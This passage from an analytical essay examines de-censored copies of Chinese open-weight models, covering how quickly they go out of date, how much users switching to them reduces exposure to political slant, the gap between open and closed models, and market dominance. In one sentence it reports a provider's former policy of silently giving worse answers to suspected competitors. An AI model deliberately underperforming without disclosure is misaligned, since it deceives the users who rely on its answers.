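A corrected copy also goes out of date when the developer releases a better model. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 99 days after R1 1776 came out. According to NVIDIA, the update raised R1's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition from 70% to 87.5%. R1 1776 didn't include that improvement, so a user who cared much more about mathematics than about censorship would reasonably have gone back to DeepSeek.

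Teams that correct Qwen models face the same problem more often. Multiverse Computing published its corrected Qwen 3.6 in July 2026, and Interpretic AI corrected Qwen3.8-27B at the end of October. A week later, Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presented a second corrected copy of Qwen3.8-27B. By early December, the Qwen team was uploading Qwen4 to its Hugging Face page.

Nous Research published its training examples, its 803 test questions and the judge's instructions, which makes it easier for someone to correct the next model. By its own measurement, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's account fell from 22% to 0.9%. The average score for facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, so the corrected copy's answers still leave out a good deal. Another team could use the same examples on Qwen4, but would have to test the result again.

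People who want to correct an open model sometimes also have to wait for its weights. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For those 12 days, outsiders could do no more to correct the model than they could with a closed one.

### How much difference switching makes

Suppose a slanted model has 100 million users and each gets ten slanted answers a year, for a total of one billion. If 2% of the users move to a copy that removes 90% of the slant, they receive 18 million fewer slanted answers a year, and the total falls by 1.8%.

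As long as everyone asks similar questions, the calculation is:

*fall in exposure = share of users who move × share of the slant removed*

The table applies it to some other invented cases.

| Who moves to the corrected copy | Share of users | Slant removed | Fall in total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Individuals, with a perfect copy | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Customers of a search company that adopts the copy | 10% | 90% | 9% |
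| Customers of a large host that adopts the copy | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Customers of a large host, with a mediocre copy | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Perfecting a corrected copy hardly matters if only 2% of people use it. Persuading one large host to adopt even a mediocre copy would help far more people, and the host's customers wouldn't need to know that the original model had needed correcting.

People who switch probably ask more political questions than other users. If they would have received five times as many slanted answers as everyone else, their switching reduces total exposure by 8.3%. But they are also the most likely to know about the slant already, so they may have been the least likely to believe it.

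Perplexity has, on a small scale, both corrected a model and hosted the corrected copy, so its customers also encountered the refusals that returned after compression. A host that adopts a corrected copy takes over some of the original developer's power, but unlike with a closed model, a rival host can offer another version of the same weights.

### The threat of leaving

A company might avoid biasing its model because it fears losing customers, even if few of them ever leave. If a closed provider earns $10 billion a year, losing 2% of its customers would cost it about $200 million, and its owner would need to value a political slant very highly to accept that. The risk of losing that 2% could therefore be enough to deter the company, even though their leaving would barely change total exposure to the slant.

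How many users alternatives and corrected copies reach depends on whether customers notice a model's slant and mind it. Customers also need a suitable alternative, and by December 2026 the best open-weight models were good enough for many of them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December, so Kimi was about three months behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, compared with 130 days for R1 at release. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

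Other measures suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide. Kimi also did less well with real users than on tests. On Agent Arena, which judges models from people's work with AI agents, it came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

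Even a three-month gap deters some customers. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Switching away from a closed model doesn't always save money either. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

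The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so a customer who leaves ChatGPT over an American slant may get a Chinese one instead. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's calculation. A corrected copy of a Chinese model could be the better choice, if somebody has made one and keeps it up to date.

Some evidence suggests that open models put pressure on closed developers' prices. An economist at the financial company Ramp told ChinaFile that some American businesses tried DeepSeek, then switched to inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ramp estimated that only 0.1% of American businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. Both are consistent with closed providers cutting prices in response to cheap competition, although they might have cut them anyway. Ramp's estimate leaves out businesses that run DeepSeek's weights themselves or rent them from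 another company.

Open models have also pushed some developers of closed models to release open ones. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this kind of change to competitive pressure from openly licensed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, that August.

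It is much harder to find a closed provider that removed a political slant because customers were leaving for an open model. Anthropic did drop its policy of silently giving worse answers to suspected competitors. The researchers who complained could have taken their work elsewhere, but public embarrassment alone may have prompted the change.

Political bias is probably a weak reason to leave a model because few customers run into it. Carl Franzen, executive editor of VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models to answer questions like "Where is my order?" more often than questions about Taiwan. On Reddit, one DeepSeek user wrote that China's internal matters "are not mine". A company has a stronger reason to leave over bias that costs it money, such as insecure code or discrimination that might get it sued. Yaqiu Wang, a free speech researcher at the University of Chicago, calls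 indifference to political bias "short-sighted". She argues that censorship also shapes what a model learns, so falsehoods can appear in subjects unrelated to politics.

### Open-weight models can dominate too

In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens processed on OpenRouter, or nearly 40%. That was more than the other nine models in the top ten combined, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A year ago, the platform's leading model handled about 12% of tokens. Seven of the top ten models were Chinese and handled 65.8% of all tokens, while the three American models handled 7.3%.

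Most of this traffic comes from software agents, but it still shows that the ability to correct a model has little effect on its popularity. In Nous Research's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash adopted the Chinese government's account in 16% of its answers about subjects such as surveillance and democracy. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models by editing a line of code, and they moved towards DeepSeek.

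Qwen also dominates as the starting point for other people's models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that it overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models there were based on Chinese ones. According to American government figures they cite, developers had been publishing more models derived from Alibaba's than from those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. The state newspaper China Daily was still celebrating Qwen's lead in August 2026, in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

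CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh", the bear that Chinese internet users have compared to Xi Jinping. Developers have kept adopting Chinese models despite years of similar reports. They care about performance, price and permission to modify the model, and most of their products have nothing to do with Tiananmen.

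Nous Research argues that open weights make the world less dependent on the views of a few AI companies, "so long as there are companies like Nous" to alter the weights. If thousands of developers build on Qwen and nobody corrects it, they spread one company's choices about as effectively as a popular closed model would. Correcting Qwen afterwards does little for these developers' models, because each contains its own copy of the old weights. Hirundo had to publish a separate update for each of the 17 decision models it corrected.

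A large number of open-weight models does not guarantee variety either. Interconnects calls their adoption "brutally concentrated", since far more developers compete for attention than in the closed-model market, which has about four serious providers. A small company's corrected copy has to compete with all these developers' models, often including a newer version of the model it corrects.

### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

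Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the future supply depends partly on the Chinese government, which could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, but also to keep AI secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these aims.

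Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown. People in China must identify themselves to get online, the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and the weights already contain some political discipline. Corrected copies remove that discipline, but ChinaFile found no clear sign that Beijing minds how easily foreigners can do this. It might mind more if such copies became popular inside China. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

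American limits on chip exports, which began in 2022, make it harder for Chinese companies to train new models, so tighter limits could mean fewer or weaker releases. But a company that lacks the chips to serve millions of users while training its next model has a good reason to publish the weights and let others run it. With plenty of chips, it might prefer to sell access. Meinhardt and colleagues add that the chip shortage has encouraged Chinese developers to build efficient models, which are also cheaper for outsiders to use.

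Companies could stop releasing open models for commercial reasons, without any government order. Zixuan Li of Z.ai told developers on Reddit that open models create a larger market for the company's paid services. That argument holds only while enough people pay, and Meinhardt and colleagues consider the long-term prospects of such strategies uncertain. The investor James Wang told ChinaFile that Chinese companies may start to close their models if they think they have a significant lead. Alibaba has already kept some models closed, including Qwen3 Max.

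American companies could make up some of the loss. In July 2025 the White House called for leading open models "founded on American values", and Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. But American developers have mostly kept their best models closed. Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already one of the company's older models.

If the releases stopped, people could go on correcting the weights they already had, but those models would soon be outdated. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro falls another day behind the best closed models every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Without one, it would be 15 months behind by December 2027, and even a perfectly corrected copy would appeal to very few people.
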